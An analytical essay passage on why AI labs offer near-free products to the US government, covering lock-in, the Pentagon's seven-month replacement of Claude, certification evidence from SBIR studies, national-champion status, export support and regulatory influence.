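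Tillipman applied the rule to OneGov in a March 2026 paper. She argued that the real costs come after the promotion, when an agency depends on a tool and has lost much of its bargaining power. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote, as FedScoop reported. She advised agencies to secure good terms, and the ability to walk away, while the tools were still cheap.

The renewals turned out better for agencies than this warning suggests. Besides the discount, OpenAI agreed to most-favored pricing protections, according to Bot Mutiny. Such protections normally bar a supplier from charging a customer more than similar buyers pay, so a supplier planning to overcharge captive agencies would not want them. OpenAI must also give GSA data on usage and savings, and the two sides will review progress after a year. GSA evidently still had some leverage, perhaps because it negotiated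 for the whole government and could turn to other labs.

But any usage-based bill is a large increase from $1, and agencies had little time to plan for it. OpenAI's new agreement became public three weeks before the old deal ended, and Anthropic's four days before. An agency that disliked the new terms could hardly have run a competition in that time.

### Microsoft's free upgrade in 2021

Microsoft is the clearest precedent for the whole sequence. In August 2021, after serious cyberattacks on federal agencies, President Biden asked technology companies to help improve the country's security, and Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services. ProPublica reported in November 2024 that Microsoft also gave agencies a free, temporary upgrade to a more expensive license that included its security products, and sent consultants to install them.

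Former Microsoft employees told ProPublica that the company expected agencies to start paying when the free period ended, because removing the products would by then be costly and disruptive. Large parts of the government, including the military services, took the upgrade and later paid for it. Some of Microsoft's competitors lost business as agencies dropped their security tools. Microsoft said its only aim was to meet an urgent request from the administration. Both accounts could be true, since the agencies had a security problem and the upgrade brought Microsoft new sales.

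Microsoft's case shows that a free government offer can turn into lasting paid business, but the AI labs start from a weaker position. Agencies already ran Windows and Office, and Microsoft's security products fitted into them. An agency also has good reason to run one main set of security tools across its network, while its staff can easily use two chat assistants.

Google is the closest match among the labs. Its OneGov agreement includes 20 percent off its cloud services and builds on an earlier deal that gave agencies 71 percent off Google Workspace, its office software. Google can therefore profit even if it makes nothing from Gemini, as long as Gemini brings agencies to its other products. That may be why Google has extended the $0.47 price twice while OpenAI and Anthropic have started to charge for usage, although neither Google nor GSA has explained the extensions.

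### The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic over military usage terms was an unusually direct test of lock-in. Before the break, a senior Pentagon official said Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). On March 3, 2026, the Pentagon gave itself and its contractors six months to stop using Anthropic's products.

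People disagreed about how hard it would be for the Pentagon to replace Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, expected minimal disruption because OpenAI's models were already running, others would follow, and the workflows were very similar, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CTO predicts minimal disruption in Anthropic exit*. Pentagon users thought a full replacement could take up to 18 months, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months*. They worried less about buying a new model than about retraining tools, rebuilding connections and rechecking that the systems worked.

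Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers. Moving the last third took about as long as moving the first two-thirds. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that classified work was still moving in September, when officials expected to finish by October.

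The Pentagon stopped using Claude in early October, according to a Korean news report that cites the BBC (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). It missed its end-of-August target by more than a month because Claude was part of several systems. The military had used the model in Palantir's Maven Smart System, among other places, to sort and analyze intelligence. Later that month, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

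The migration took about seven months, far closer to Michael's forecast than to the users'. This is strong evidence that a model can be removed even after it is inside government systems, because Claude had a long head start on classified networks and its position there should have been about as secure as any lab's.

The Pentagon's migration is weaker evidence about ordinary lock-in. The Pentagon left under orders from the top, with a deadline, during a public fight. An agency that could save 10 percent by changing supplier would be unlikely to put its staff through the same thing. The Pentagon hasn't published the cost of the migration, and "two-thirds of workflows" could include many simple ones. Officials and Palantir also had reasons to make the change sound easy. In terms of the worked example, the Pentagon showed that it could pay the switching cost, but not whether that cost was $15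 or $1,500 per user.

Palantir's platform stayed in use when the model inside it changed. Much of the lock-in in government AI may therefore be to companies like Palantir, which connect models to an agency's data and can swap one model for another. A lab that reaches the government through such a partner gets in faster but may be easier to replace.

### Several suppliers and payment by use

The Pentagon has since changed how it buys AI. In May 2026 Michael said it would never again rely on a single supplier (Defense One, *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*, 2026). At the end of August it added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to an internal portal that already offered Gemini (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Soldiers and analysts can now compare the three assistants on the same task, and the Pentagon can drop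 one while its staff keep using the other two.

Civilian agencies had done something similar with less planning. HHS made ChatGPT available to its workforce and added Claude a couple of months later, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. Because each cost $1, the department had no reason to choose between them.

Usage pricing makes it affordable to keep two suppliers. When suppliers charge for every user, an agency with two assistants pays twice for each employee, which gives it a reason to choose one. When agencies pay only for what they use, with no minimum, a second supplier costs almost nothing until somebody uses it. An agency can also move one task at a time, starting with the easiest. This makes it harder for either supplier to charge the large premium in the worked example.

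But usage pricing also has attractions for a lab. The research firm Gartner warned that costs become difficult to predict, partly because suppliers don't make clear how they count and bill tokens. A Forrester analyst quoted in Wilkinson (2026), *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, observed that a small group of heavy users can also account for a disproportionate share of the bill. These may be the people who would find it hardest to leave. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* identified power users, who had built the most customized workflows and knew the model's weaknesses, as the staff most exposed to the change.

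In the worked example, every user had the same switching cost. Suppose instead that each user can choose a supplier, and that half of the 10,000 are casual users who would lose $50 by moving while the other half are heavy users who would lose $250. The average is still $150. If the lab adds $50 per user, it keeps everyone and collects $500,000. If it adds $250, it loses the casual users but collects $1.25 million from the heavy users, just enough to pay for the free year. A lab can therefore lose many casual users and still recover the cost of the free year if its heavy users stay. Under usage pricing, those heavy users also supply most of its revenue.

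### Staff habits may bind more than technology

Tillipman responds to the evidence that models are replaceable by arguing that users' habits may be the strongest source of lock-in. She doubts that the OneGov deals create traditional technical lock-in to a single product, but believes that "behavioral lock-in" already exists. Most people stay with a tool because switching is a nuisance.

Some Pentagon staff considered Claude better than the alternatives and were reluctant to give it up, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Some delayed the switch, and others prepared to return to Claude because they expected the dispute to end. They did not stop the migration, but the leadership was determined to complete it. In an ordinary renewal, senior officials are unlikely to care much which assistant a department uses, so its staff's preferences could decide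 the matter.

In March 2026, for example, HHS told employees to stop using Claude and move their work to its other approved tools, including ChatGPT and Gemini. The FDA began moving its internal assistant, Elsa, from Claude to Gemini. Yet in October, as the $1 deal neared its end, HHS announced that it planned to give Anthropic an interim contract without competition, to continue its "existing Claude deployment". According to *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (Alder, 2026), the department argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which it listed as chat, drafting, summarization, data analysis, access to applications and administrative controls.

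Every major lab sells something that fits this description. Tillipman told Alder that the notice looked like an admission of dependence, and that avoiding the trouble of switching is not a normal justification for skipping competition. This is the best evidence so far that a near-free offer led to a paid contract that rivals had no chance to win. Notably, the FDA could start replacing the model inside Elsa, while the department wanted to keep the version its employees used directly.

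The award may have a more innocent explanation. HHS described it as a limited bridge to a competition in which several suppliers could win, and letting a tool lapse for a few months would help nobody. Staff may also prefer Claude because it does the work better. The FDA employee who complained in March said there was no substitute for it in serious scientific work and doubted that Gemini could replace it. If so, the department is staying because of quality, and the free year was a fair trial. The notice doesn't settle this, but it describes Claude in terms of everyday chatbot functions, which makes it harder for HHS to justify the award on quality.

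There is no sign that Anthropic used its position to charge HHS an inflated price. A week after Alder's article, Anthropic offered every agency 40 percent off. If users' habits helped Anthropic, they did so by keeping its product in use long enough for the company to be paid.

Anthropic's growth can be explained in the same two ways. The company reports that weekly users of Claude for Government rose about eightfold between February and late October 2026, even though the President ordered agencies to drop it at the start of that period. The increase suggests strong demand, and perhaps loyalty. Lock-in keeps existing users from leaving, but after an eightfold increase most users must be new.

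If an agency drops a popular AI assistant, its staff may keep using it without any of the agency's controls. In a Thomson Reuters study cited by FedScoop, 27 percent of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organization hadn't approved. The risk of unapproved use gives managers another reason to renew.

### Why labs match each other's prices

If lock-in rewards the lab that arrives first, the OneGov offers were a poor way to get it, because all four labs made theirs within about two months. Hardly any agency would have used one product for long before it could buy the others for almost nothing. GSA also lists Perplexity, a smaller company best known for AI search, at $0.25 per agency. Claude had a real head start on classified networks, but when the Pentagon lost patience with Anthropic, it brought in several suppliers at once.

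A lab may still have good reason to match its rivals' offers. In the worked example, a lab that stayed out while a competitor gave 10,000 employees a free year would later have to underbid that competitor by $1.5 million or offer a model good enough to justify the difference. Closing that gap across an entire government could cost far more than serving many light users for a year. The near-free prices make the most sense as a defense against being shut out, and they can be worth the expense even if no lab ever manages to overcharge an agency.

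## Legitimacy as a trusted supplier and national champion

An agency that pays $1 for a chat assistant can still be a valuable customer if other buyers take notice. A bank or hospital deciding whether to trust a lab with confidential records may feel safer if the Treasury or the Pentagon already does. Government contracts may also help a lab become a national champion, a company that a government supports because it sees the company as serving the national interest.

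### What a government purchase tells other buyers

In March 2026 OpenAI signed a deal to sell its models to US defense and civilian agencies through Amazon's cloud, for classified and unclassified work, according to Reuters. The expected revenue was small, but The Information reported, according to PYMNTS's summary, that the contract could help OpenAI win bigger corporate customers, because large companies often take high-profile government work as a sign that a supplier is trustworthy. OpenAI was reportedly dropping side projects at the time to concentrate on business and coding customers, so it had good reason to want such a sign. But PYMNTS quoted nobody at OpenAI making this argument, so it may be the reporters' own reasoning.

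A company's security staff normally ask a new supplier how it stores data and who can see it, then check the answers as well as they can. Government reviewers can go much further. They vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret projects, and few banks would take that long or get the same access. A bank can't read their findings, but it knows that Anthropic passed. Economists call this a certification effect, in which a respected body's approval gives outsiders information about a firm's quality that they could not easily get themselves.

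Government approval is an informative signal only if weak suppliers fail to get it. Security clearances and FedRAMP authorizations meet that condition fairly well. The $1 deals do not, because agencies had little reason to turn down a product that cost almost nothing. The Pentagon's July 2025 awards were more selective, but all four labs received one with the same ceiling. The awards may help these labs compete against a smaller newcomer, but they don't help a bank choose between OpenAI and Google.

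The labs are also famous, and certification should matter most to unknown firms. Anthropic already has many large customers, so a cautious bank can ask another bank about its experience with the company.

### What happened to startups that won government awards

The closest research is about small technology companies, not AI labs. Under the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program, 11 federal agencies set aside part of their research budgets for small firms. Economists have studied whether firms that win this funding then attract more private investment, and why.

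But agencies pick promising firms, which might have attracted investors anyway. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, avoided this problem by comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff for a grant, a method known as regression discontinuity. Officials at the Energy Department ranked the applicants in each competition, and a separate office decided how many to fund. The average competition had about ten applicants and fewer than two awards. If the office funded two firms, the second-ranked firm got a grant and the third-ranked firm got nothing, although the officials had judged them nearly equal. If such firms consistently fared differently afterwards, the grant was probably the cause.

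An early-stage grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), an earlier version of the study, reports that a $150,000 grant raised that chance from 10 to 19 percent. The grants also led to more patents and made firms more likely to earn revenue.

Investors might have responded to the government's approval or to what the firms did with the money. To find out which, Howell checked whether the officials' rankings predicted success. If officials could recognize good firms, a winner they ranked first should usually have done better than a winner they ranked second. But once Howell accounted for who had won, the rankings did not predict how the firms did, so a rational investor had no reason to treat an award as a sign of quality. Nearly all of the thirty venture capitalists she interviewed also thought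 the grants did not certify a firm's quality.

The money did help, because firms used it to build and test prototypes. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that makes generators driven by ocean waves, won a grant in May 2011 to test whether its equipment was reliable. That November it raised $1.6 million from venture investors, which its chief executive credited to the test results.

The same firms could apply for a second-stage grant of $1 million, which had little or no effect on venture capital. This weakens the case that investors follow the government's lead, since a second award should be a stronger endorsement. But almost 40 percent of the first-stage winners never applied for the larger grant, as Howell explained in a later NBER summary, *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. Many had already found investors, so the firms that did apply were not typical. Howell did not rule out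 certification, but concluded that it could not explain the large effect of the first-stage grant.

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the labs' situation because it studies the Air Force, and the military buys technology as well as funding it. The Air Force ran two kinds of competition side by side. "Conventional" competitions asked for something specific, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft, and paid about $150,000. "Open" competitions let firms propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need, and paid about $50,000. Both used the same review process. The study again compared firms near the cutoff, in a sample of 2,283 firms that had never won an SBIR award.

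Winning an Open award raised a firm's chance of later venture capital by about 12 percentage points and its chance of a later defense contract outside the SBIR program by 11.4 points. Winning a Conventional award raised neither chance and mainly made another SBIR award more likely.

| Award | Usual amount | Effect on the chance of later venture capital |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, first stage | $150,000 | Up from 10 to 19 percent |
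| Energy Department, second stage | $1 million | Little or none |
| Air Force, Open | $50,000 | Up about 12 percentage points |
| Air Force, Conventional | $150,000 | No measurable effect |

Howell and colleagues think Open winners did better because they could show investors that a large military customer was interested in something they were already developing for the private market. They distinguish this from certification because a winner has to do some work, even if only a short paper, to prove that its technology is useful to the military. Neither the money nor the government's approval explains the pattern, since Conventional winners passed the same review and received three times as much, yet investors ignored the award.

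The proof also helped winners beyond the Air Force, as about half of their later defense contracts outside the program came from other services. The drone and software maker Anduril got its first government contract through an Open award in 2019 and then won at least $756 million in contracts through 2023. Anduril is an extreme case, though, and the averages are uncertain. Among firms that had applied to both kinds of competition, the effect on venture capital was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for firms' characteristics.

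Some older evidence supports the other side. Toole and Czarnitzki (2005), in *Biomedical Academic Entrepreneurship Through the SBIR Program*, found that biomedical firms were more likely to receive venture capital if they had completed a second-stage project, and considered this consistent with certification. But firms that can finish such a project may be better than the rest, and investors may notice that for themselves. Santoleri et al., who studied European research grants, caution that the effect of certification is hard to separate from that of funding, and that no direct causal evidence on certification exists.

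Only part of this research applies to a frontier lab. A $2 million payment can transform a startup with five employees, but it pays for almost nothing at a company with billions in revenue. The Air Force explanation fits the labs better. An agency that uses ChatGPT every day shows other agencies that the product works under government rules, and they can reuse some of its security paperwork. The signal therefore probably helps a lab most in winning other government customers, so it is a reason to expect more public-sector revenue, not a benefit separate from that revenue.

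A federal security review may help a lab win corporate customers even if it does nothing to attract venture capitalists, who are interested in growth. The review directly addresses a hospital's concern about whether patient records will leak, for example. Nobody seems to have measured how much it helps with such customers.

When the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a security risk, it created a rough test of how a lab fares commercially without the government's approval. Some commercial customers hesitated, but the company's run-rate revenue more than doubled between March and May 2026, and investors valued it at almost $1 trillion. Anthropic might have grown even faster with the government's approval but evidently did not need it, though a less well-known lab might.

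### How a lab comes to represent its country

Governments have long favored particular companies in industries such as aircraft and telecommunications. Once officials decide that an industry matters to national power, they come to see one or two domestic companies as the country's best hope in it, promote them abroad and find it hard to let them fail. Selling to the government could speed up this process, since an AI lab that serves the military and intelligence agencies can present itself as part of the country's strength.

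OpenAI got its most visible endorsement without such a sale. In January 2025, President Trump stood beside Altman at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centers. OpenAI for Government and the $200 million Pentagon award came five months later. OpenAI already had some federal customers by January, but they are unlikely to be why it was invited. Its size, fame and promised investment are better explanations.

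In May 2025 OpenAI began to use this standing abroad through a program called OpenAI for Countries. The company wanted to spread what it called "democratic AI", starting with ten projects in individual countries or regions. It offered, in coordination with the US government, to help build data centers in partner countries and to adapt ChatGPT to local languages and needs. In return, it hoped those countries would invest in Stargate.

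RTÉ reported that eleven countries had signed up to OpenAI's program by January 2026, each with a different arrangement. Estonia, for example, is bringing an educational version of ChatGPT into its secondary schools. OpenAI had hired George Osborne, a former British finance minister, to run the program, and that month he and Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, pitched it to officials in Davos. Osborne's background makes him a good person to persuade ministers, and his argument in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) is designed for them: countries that fail to use AI fully could fall behind in ways that are difficult to reverse.

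On November 17, 2026, OpenAI agreed with Chile's science ministry to support the use of AI in public administration, train civil servants and help startups. The agreement isn't binding, specifies no investment and leaves the details for later, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*. A memorandum like this gives a lab access to ministers, but they can still buy from another supplier.

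### Washington supports 33 groups of exporters

The Chile agreement is supported by the Commerce Department's American SI Exports Program, in which OpenAI calls itself an "anchor partner". President Trump ordered the program's creation in July 2025. Companies form consortia that offer foreign buyers a whole package, from chips and data centers to models and applications, and the government helps them sell it. The department is also setting up a center as the "primary national gateway" for such exports, according to the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026).

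*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department chose its first 33 consortia in November 2026 and that they get priority when officials review their exports. Export controls can delay a large chip sale for months, so a faster review is valuable. Other support is less certain, since a federal notice makes any help conditional, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen AI* (2026). The department only began taking applications for specific export deals on November 30, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). By early December, it was too soon for the program to have produced many sales.

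Washington spreads this export support widely, which matters to a lab deciding whether to seek government customers. The list includes Salesforce, which sells business software. Before it was released, The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic, then still in court with the Pentagon, might be on it too. If a lab that the military regards as a security risk can be a candidate for export support, then good relations with the military are not a requirement. With 33 groups on the list, the program looks more like an industry-wide benefit than the selection of a champion.

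The support may also add little to what companies would have sold without it. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to use the program as a foreign policy tool rather than to approve deals that the industry would pursue anyway. The government can open a market when it controls a permission that companies need. In November 2026 it agreed to let Qatar import tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Chipmakers benefit directly, though a lab could later rent the data centers that Qatar builds.

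### OpenAI and the federal backstop

The most valuable benefit a national champion can hope for is a government rescue. In the fall of 2025 OpenAI planned to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, while Altman expected annualized revenue of just over $20 billion by the end of the year. On November 5 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps the government to help finance its chips. She mentioned a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would make borrowing cheaper and let the company borrow more.

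If the Treasury promised to repay a loan that OpenAI couldn't, the lender would charge less interest because taxpayers would bear the loss. On $100 billion of debt, a rate one percentage point lower would save $1 billion a year, twice what Anthropic hoped to earn from the whole public sector in 2026. Even a small chance of such a guarantee could therefore be worth more to a lab than its government contracts.

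The reaction was hostile, and Friar wrote the same night that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that her use of the word had confused her point. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that others would replace any that failed. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that make bad decisions. But he acknowledged discussing loan guarantees for American chip factories. That fall he had also told the economist Tyler Cowen that he expected the government to become AI's insurer of last resort, though he seems to have been thinking of a general catastrophe, not OpenAI's debts.

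Sacks's answer helps explain why government sales are unlikely to earn a lab a rescue. Governments rescue companies they can't replace. In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10 percent in the struggling chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, some of it from a program to secure chips for the military. No other American-owned company could make advanced processors on a similar scale. AI models are much easier to replace, as the Pentagon showed when it removed Claude in about seven months and gave the work to Anthropic's competitors.

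Even without a promise of rescue, lenders may assume that Washington would step in if a lab's collapse threatened the banks or the stock market, and so lend to it at lower interest rates. But this protection comes from owing a great deal of money to important creditors, so selling chat assistants to the FDA adds little to it.

### Mistral and Cohere have fewer rivals at home

Smaller countries have fewer labs, and their governments treat those labs more like traditional national champions. In France, the state investment bank Bpifrance invested in Mistral, a Paris lab, in its first funding round in 2023. In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron told television viewers to download Mistral's assistant instead of ChatGPT. The French armed forces ministry announced an agreement in January 2026 that lets the military and several public research bodies use Mistral's models on French infrastructure.

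Canada has done something similar for Cohere, a Toronto lab that sells mainly to businesses. In December 2024 the government committed up to C$240 million to help the company pay for computing power in Canada. In August 2025 the two signed a memorandum on how public servants might use Cohere's products.

In both France and Canada, public money came before the best-known government deal, so the deal cannot have led to the funding. Both countries seem to want a domestic supplier so that they don't have to rely entirely on American ones, and each has only one obvious candidate. An American lab can't easily become a national champion in the same way, however many agencies it serves, because it has several strong domestic rivals.

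Official support has not made Mistral a large company. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in February 2026 that annualized revenue had passed $400 million. Anthropic's was more than 45 times as high a few weeks later. A $50 million government contract would have been a major sale for Mistral but a very small one for Anthropic.

### Standing at home can put off buyers abroad

SpaceX, which owns xAI, described the drawback in its amended prospectus of June 2026. The *S-1/A* warns that SpaceX's work for US defense and government agencies might make it seem closely aligned with the government or the military, which could discourage consumers, businesses and foreign governments from buying its products. Some governments might also hesitate to rely on satellite services that could be restricted for geopolitical reasons. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder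 lawsuits, and Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* notes that many of these statements are boilerplate. The warning is therefore not evidence that SpaceX has lost customers.

However, SpaceX has lost at least one government contract. In 2025 the Canadian province of Ontario canceled a C$100 million contract for rural internet from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service, in retaliation for American tariffs. Musk's work for the Trump administration made the company an obvious target. The case may not apply to AI labs, because the contract was for satellite internet and few companies have an owner so closely identified with a president.

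A foreign buyer of an American AI model has more practical worries, since American courts can order a US company to hand over data it stores abroad and the US government can cut off access. In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline. Roytburg wrote that foreign customers might drift toward homegrown alternatives as a result.

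Anthropic's foreign customers lost access even though the company was on worse terms with Washington than any other American lab at the time, so closeness to the government was not the cause. A ministry in Berlin would run a similar risk with any American supplier. Much of this distrust would remain even if a lab refused all military work, because the lab would still be American. Selling to the Pentagon adds to the distrust mainly where buyers object to the military connection itself or fear that the lab would put the Pentagon's wishes ahead of theirs.

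In January 2026 the French government announced that it would replace Microsoft Teams and Zoom with its own video-calling software across the state by 2027. This was ordinary office software, but officials cited security and dependence on foreign suppliers, concerns that also apply to AI. When Mensch discussed Mistral's growth, he said Europeans had realized how heavily they depended on American digital services. Mistral's annualized revenue had been only about $20 million a year earlier. Demand for AI was rising everywhere, though, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from buyers avoiding American labs.

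Many other governments have kept buying, partly because they have few alternatives. China has its own models, but Roytburg said Europe has "no real answer". Chile signed its agreement with OpenAI five months after the Commerce Department's order. OpenAI (2025) announced that Britain, which has an active AI industry of its own, had signed a memorandum with the company in July 2025 to speed up the use of AI. Governments can also use an American assistant for routine tasks and a domestic model for defense. OpenAI's offer to build data centers in partner countries may calm fears about where data is stored, but it would not protect a customer from an American export order, which OpenAI would have to obey.

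Even a mild reaction abroad could cancel out what a lab earns from agencies at home. Suppose a third of Anthropic's sales came from outside the United States. At its March 2026 run-rate of $19 billion, that would be about $6.3 billion, and losing 8 percent of it would offset the $500 million the company hoped to earn from the public sector that year. At the May run-rate of $47 billion, losing a little over 3 percent would offset the same amount. A loss of that size would be hard to detect in a company whose revenue was doubling within months, so the lack of a visible drop so far doesn't prove that government work hasn't hurt sales abroad.

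## Regulatory goodwill and influence over policy

Closeness to Washington may put off some buyers abroad, but it could be worth a lot at home because federal rules affect everything a lab sells. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's sales by 15 percent. At the May 2026 run-rate, a rule that delayed the release by one month would cost the company about $590 million in sales, more than it hoped to earn from the whole public sector that year.

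Having government customers might help a lab with such rules by earning it goodwill and influence. Goodwill means officials treat the lab more gently, for example by dropping an inquiry or granting an export license sooner. Influence means the lab helps shape what officials think and what they write into the rules. A lab can have one without the other. For example, officials might take its advice on how to design a safety test and still penalize it for failing that test.

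### Decisions that could go a lab's way

Five kinds of federal decision matter most to the labs.

| Decision | What a lab could gain | Who would share the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption (federal action that overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject) | One set of rules, perhaps a weaker one | Every AI company |
| Export limits on models | Freedom to sell its newest models abroad | Possibly nobody else |
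| Testing before release | A shorter wait | Every frontier lab |
| Copyright | Freedom to train on books and articles without paying | Every developer |
| Antitrust | No challenge to its deals with cloud and chip companies | Mainly its partners |

Officials have the most discretion to favor one lab in export control and antitrust, where they act against particular companies. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department restricted foreign use of two models, both made by Anthropic.

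Labs have less room to influence copyright policy because judges decide most of the disputes. In September 2025, two months after its Pentagon award, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books. If a contractor infringes a copyright while working for the government and with the government's consent, federal law requires the owner to sue the government instead. But that protection only covers work for the government, so it wouldn't help a lab that copied books to train a model for general use.

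A sale to a government agency could earn a lab better treatment because its executives get to know officials and can call them when a problem comes up. It could also give the agency a reason to want the lab to succeed. For example, a health agency that uses Claude every day might object if another department proposed a rule that would take Claude away. Officials who rely on a product may also hesitate to punish the company that makes it.

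All of these routes are weak because the officials who buy AI are rarely the ones who regulate it. GSA negotiates prices, while the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce antitrust law. Google had been selling to federal agencies for years when the Justice Department sued it in 2020 over its search monopoly. The department won in 2024 and asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but the judge refused.

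A government's reliance on a supplier is unlikely to protect that supplier if it has capable rivals, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic illustrates. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems in February 2026. A senior Pentagon official nonetheless said the department was "dead serious" about cutting Anthropic off, and eight days later it began to do so. Because the military relied on Claude, Anthropic got a six-month transition, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were already running on unclassified systems, so officials could expect to find a replacement.

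Anthropic seems to think goodwill affects sales at least as much as sales affect goodwill. It warns in its prospectus that its policy positions and its executives' statements could lead to investigations, selective enforcement or worse treatment in government contracts, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The company also mentions a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and possible antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. Such warnings are partly boilerplate, but Anthropic expects to continue its political advocacy, which suggests that it values influence over policy enough to risk some goodwill.

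### A shorter review for every lab

The clearest favor of 2026 was a shorter period for government testing of frontier models before release. A draft executive order, which Politico published on May 22, would have given the government 90 days to examine a model. President Trump was due to sign it in late May but held off after industry pushback, including from David Sacks, according to a consultant quoted by PPC Land. The consulting firm EY says White House officials also worried about the order's effect on innovation. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the version he signed on June 2 cut the period to a month.

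If a new model raises sales by 15 percent, as in the example above, those 60 days were worth about $1.2 billion to a company of Anthropic's size. The true value was smaller, because participation is voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Anthropic got the same 30 days as its rivals while it was suing the Pentagon, so the favor went to the whole industry. Sacks, one of those who had pushed back, is a venture capitalist and doesn't run a lab.

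### What research says about connected companies

Economists have studied whether companies with political connections are punished less when they break the rules. Simple comparisons can mislead, because a company that expects trouble with regulators has more reason to make political donations. *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* (Heitz, Wang and Wang, 2021) addresses this problem by looking at close elections.

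When a candidate wins by a few votes, luck largely decides which donors gain a connection to a member of Congress, much as a grant cutoff separated nearly equal firms in Howell's research. Heitz and colleagues looked at elections from 1980 to 2010 decided by less than 5 percent and calculated the share of candidates backed by each company who won. They then counted how often the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) investigated and penalized the company under the Clean Air Act over the following year. The sample had 4,805 observations, each covering one company in one year.

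Connected companies polluted about as much as the others, and the EPA investigated them about as often, but they received fewer penalties and smaller fines. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of a company's candidates who won, or about 32 percentage points, was associated with 4.4 percent lower total penalties. By the same estimate, a company whose candidates all won would pay about 13 percent less than one whose candidates all lost. The effect was stronger when the politician had power over the agency or when the company was important to the politician, for example as a large donor.

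The percentages are rough, because at least three-quarters of the observations had no penalty (companies averaged 0.235 a year) and a few huge fines dominate the totals. Still, it is plausible that officials investigated by routine and showed leniency later, when they had more discretion. A 2014 study by Maria Correia similarly found that the Securities and Exchange Commission was less likely to take action against companies with long-standing ties to politicians.

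Both studies measure ties to politicians, mostly through donations, and a software contract creates no such tie. Research on federal contractors is less encouraging for the labs. In 2013 Lillian Mills, Sarah Nutter and Casey Schwab found that contractors paid more federal tax if their government work was visible and important to their business, though the effect was weaker for those with more bargaining power. This may be because the public dislikes companies that depend on taxpayers' money while paying little tax themselves, so such companies have to be careful. A frontier lab gets too little of its revenue from agencies to fit that description well, but it also lacks the bargaining power of a company that the government can't replace.

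### Preemption, from the 2025 proposals to December 2026

State AI laws are the rules labs have most openly asked Washington to remove. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed protecting labs from state laws on frontier model security if they voluntarily worked with a federal testing office. Google also asked for federal rules to replace differing state ones. Anthropic took the other side, and when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws that May, Amodei argued against it in The New York Times.

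The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, about two weeks after OpenAI announced its Pentagon award. In December 2025 President Trump tried an executive order instead. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their broadband funding, but an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal move toward preemption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

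On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft AI bill. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face an audit every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer groups also opposed it. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

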